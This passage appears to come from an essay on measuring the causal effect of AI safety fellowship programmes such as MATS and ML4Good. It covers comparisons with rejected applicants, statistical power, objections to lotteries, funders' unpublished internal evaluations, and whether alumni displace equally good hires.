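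An evaluator can also get more precision by using a looser comparison group. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list from 2,203 applications in summer 2026. Comparing these two groups would take slightly more than two such cohorts to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect. One cohort would be enough if the comparison group included all 393 applicants who received no offer but had been invited to a work test or interview or ranked by a mentor. However, mentors had considered 330 of these applicants and declined to rank them, so including them brings back some of the selection effect.

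### Speed, mentors and short timelines

Kidd objected that the study would test MATS against an aim it doesn't have. He wrote that its main goal is to bring talented people into the field sooner, not to ensure that none of them would have been hired without it, which is why it picks the strongest applicants. He added that MATS pays less than a full-time job in the field and carries less prestige, so anyone with a better option would presumably take it. This is a fair inference about a fellow's options on the day she accepts, but she might have received a job offer six months later if she had declined.

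Thomas-Walters replied that the study is easier if it measures how soon people enter the field, because the date of a first job is public and gives more detail than a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the time people work in the field during the 18 months has a standard deviation of 7 months, and a fellowship adds 3 months on average. A simple comparison would then need about 85 people per group, half as many as before. The evaluator must not count the fellowship itself as work in the field, which alone would add about three months for every fellow.

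Kidd's other objections were mainly to a lottery, which the commenter from global health had suggested for one MATS intake. Mentors are unpaid, and Kidd regards them as MATS's main client. The best mentors want only the best fellows, and MATS can't make them work with people they didn't choose. Kidd also expects artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, within a few years, so he thought that even one cohort of slightly worse fellows could do serious harm by wasting top mentors' time. The results of a trial would also take another 6 to 18 months. He did see some value in knowing the answer, because it might persuade staff like him to work on something more useful.

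These are serious objections to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters had not asked for one. She argued that urgency was a reason to prefer her design, which does not force mentors to take fellows they do not want or make any cohort worse. It would also require no waiting, because by December 2026 everyone whom a programme had accepted or rejected before June 2025 had passed the 18-month mark.

Another commenter thought a lottery would be fair if organisers explained it beforehand and gave the losers a certificate saying they had been good enough to get in. The certificate would soften the disappointment, but it would also give the losers part of the benefit of a fellowship. The study would then measure the effect of the training and contacts, but not most of the effect of the credential.

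Older cohorts may also give a cleaner comparison than future ones. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers template letters that redirect applicants and help them improve. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs in April 2026, suggested that fellowships let applicants whom another fellowship narrowly rejected skip the first round of selection. Both ideas would help applicants, but they would also bring more near-misses into the field and so shrink the effect that a later study finds.

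### The people a cut-off study leaves out

Thomas-Walters called the cut-offs relatively arbitrary, but a commenter who had worked with ML4Good disagreed. A programme may receive 100 applications, find that 15 people meet a fixed standard, and admit only those 15 despite having room for 25. Whether or not the cut-off is arbitrary, the method requires applicants just above and just below it to be alike, and the same commenter expected little difference between the fifteenth applicant and the sixteenth.

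The scores may be less consistent than they look. Someone who had managed technical hiring in industry described a panel whose members turned out to have different ideas of a strong candidate, which no one could see from the final scores. Random disagreement would matter little, but if the criteria shift between rounds, the evaluator has to treat each round's cut-off separately. Programmes can check how far reviewers agree by comparing their scores on applications that more than one person reviewed.

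The commenter from ML4Good objected more fundamentally that the camps exist mostly for their best three participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve together. A cut-off study, the commenter said, would never compare those three with anyone. The team that supports effective altruism conferences had made a similar objection to Fodor and Tidmarsh's survey, since it believes that much of a conference's value comes from a few attendees who change their plans.

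Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make the most difference to marginal applicants. She conceded that her design would not measure the average effect on a whole cohort. Her answer is plausible as a claim about careers, but it leaves out how much each participant's work is worth. If a top participant's work is worth ten times a marginal participant's, raising the top participant's chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points is worth more than raising the marginal participant's by 15. Nobody has measured either increase for an alignment programme. An evaluator could compare the top participants with equally strong applicants who were admitted but couldn't come.

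### Evaluations that funders keep to themselves

Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact internally and in detail several times but had published none of these investigations. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. He argued that an independent evaluation might even be worse, because people with the expertise to judge this work are hard to hire. The most important benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the short term, and experts disagree about which research reduces that risk.

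Commenters replied that choosing the best available grant is a different task from measuring what a programme caused. Thomas-Walters wanted the investigations published so that other programmes could learn from them. Kidd's point about expertise is strong for judging how valuable an alumnus's research is, but it matters much less for checking whether they have a full-time job in the field after 18 months. Without publication, outsiders can't tell whether the internal work included any comparison group.

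In a review of its 2026 call for proposals on careers, the funder, Coefficient Giving, estimates that each dollar it recommended will create about $5,500 of social benefit, a figure it calls early and uncertain. It also notes that applicants track their outcomes in widely different ways, and says it is considering a project to set clearer standards. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it wrote almost the same thing after an earlier call for proposals on charitable giving. No common standard seems to have followed by early December 2026.

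Paying for a study would fit Coefficient Giving's existing plans, since its *Going Bigger* (2026) lists research on how to evaluate impact in giving and careers among the four areas its fund supports. Some of the data may also soon be easier to get, because Kairos, one of the 17 audited organisations, is building a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information. But no alignment programme appears to have published a comparison with rejected applicants since the audit. ML4Good's plan to follow up its own rejected applicants is the closest thing to a study under way.

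### Whether someone else would have filled the job

According to Thomas-Walters, a programme has made the field larger only if the alumnus would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Her cut-off study addresses only the first condition, and she found no evidence from the 17 programmes on the second. The closest evidence she knew of came from 80,000 Hours, which reported that 15 of its headhunting placements went to people the employer had not been considering. So 80,000 Hours probably changed who got those jobs, but the runners-up may have been just as good.

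Replacement matters most if the field has plenty of junior researchers, and Żurek's review suggests that it does. She estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would complete research programmes in 2026, though some people take more than one. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She found shortages of senior researchers who can supervise others, experienced operations staff, people who can build up the field, and grantmakers. Żurek had been in AI safety for four months, and warned that she relied heavily on a few sources, especially Kidd and MATS.

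One of those sources was 23 interviews that MATS conducted in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said that organisations have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hire only those who need little supervision, even when they could afford to hire more people. The interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. If a fellowship produces one more junior researcher for a field short of supervisors, she will often take a post that another junior researcher would have filled.

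*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on newer interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for one post, and another routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet jobs stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Most of this evidence concerns experienced people, many of them seeking non-research roles, so it is a weak guide to the market for junior researchers.

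An employer with twenty qualified candidates for a post could probably replace its first choice with someone almost as good, but an employer that leaves posts empty might have hired nobody. If 15 of a programme's 100 alumni enter the field because of it, but employers would otherwise have given 12 of those jobs to equally good people and left 3 empty, the programme has added 3 people to the field. The cost per added person is then five times what the course effect implies.

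A fellowship can help fill the empty posts even if it teaches nothing. The employers MATS interviewed gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, and a fellowship lets a known researcher watch someone work for months. One of Thomas-Walters's commenters argued that this screening benefits employers, so some of what looks like selection is an effect of the programme. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. If screening is the main benefit, though, three months may be longer than necessary. Some interviewees proposed four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Others found three months too short to tell who could work independently.

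Employers could answer the question about replacement fairly easily. Thomas-Walters suggested asking them, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this person had not applied. An employer who has just chosen a candidate has a reason to think poorly of the runner-up, so it would be better to record the finalists' scores before making an offer. Hiring records would also help, because an extra good candidate is most likely to add to the field when a post stays open for a long time, needs advertising twice or attracts few applicants per hire.

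These questions would still miss jobs that exist because of the alumni. One commenter pointed out that many jobs in AI safety are created only as fellows finish their programmes. An alumna who founds an organisation takes nobody's job and may create several, so employers' answers would understate her fellowship's effect. Thomas-Walters said she was tempted to study the hiring side next, and asked organisations to share their data.
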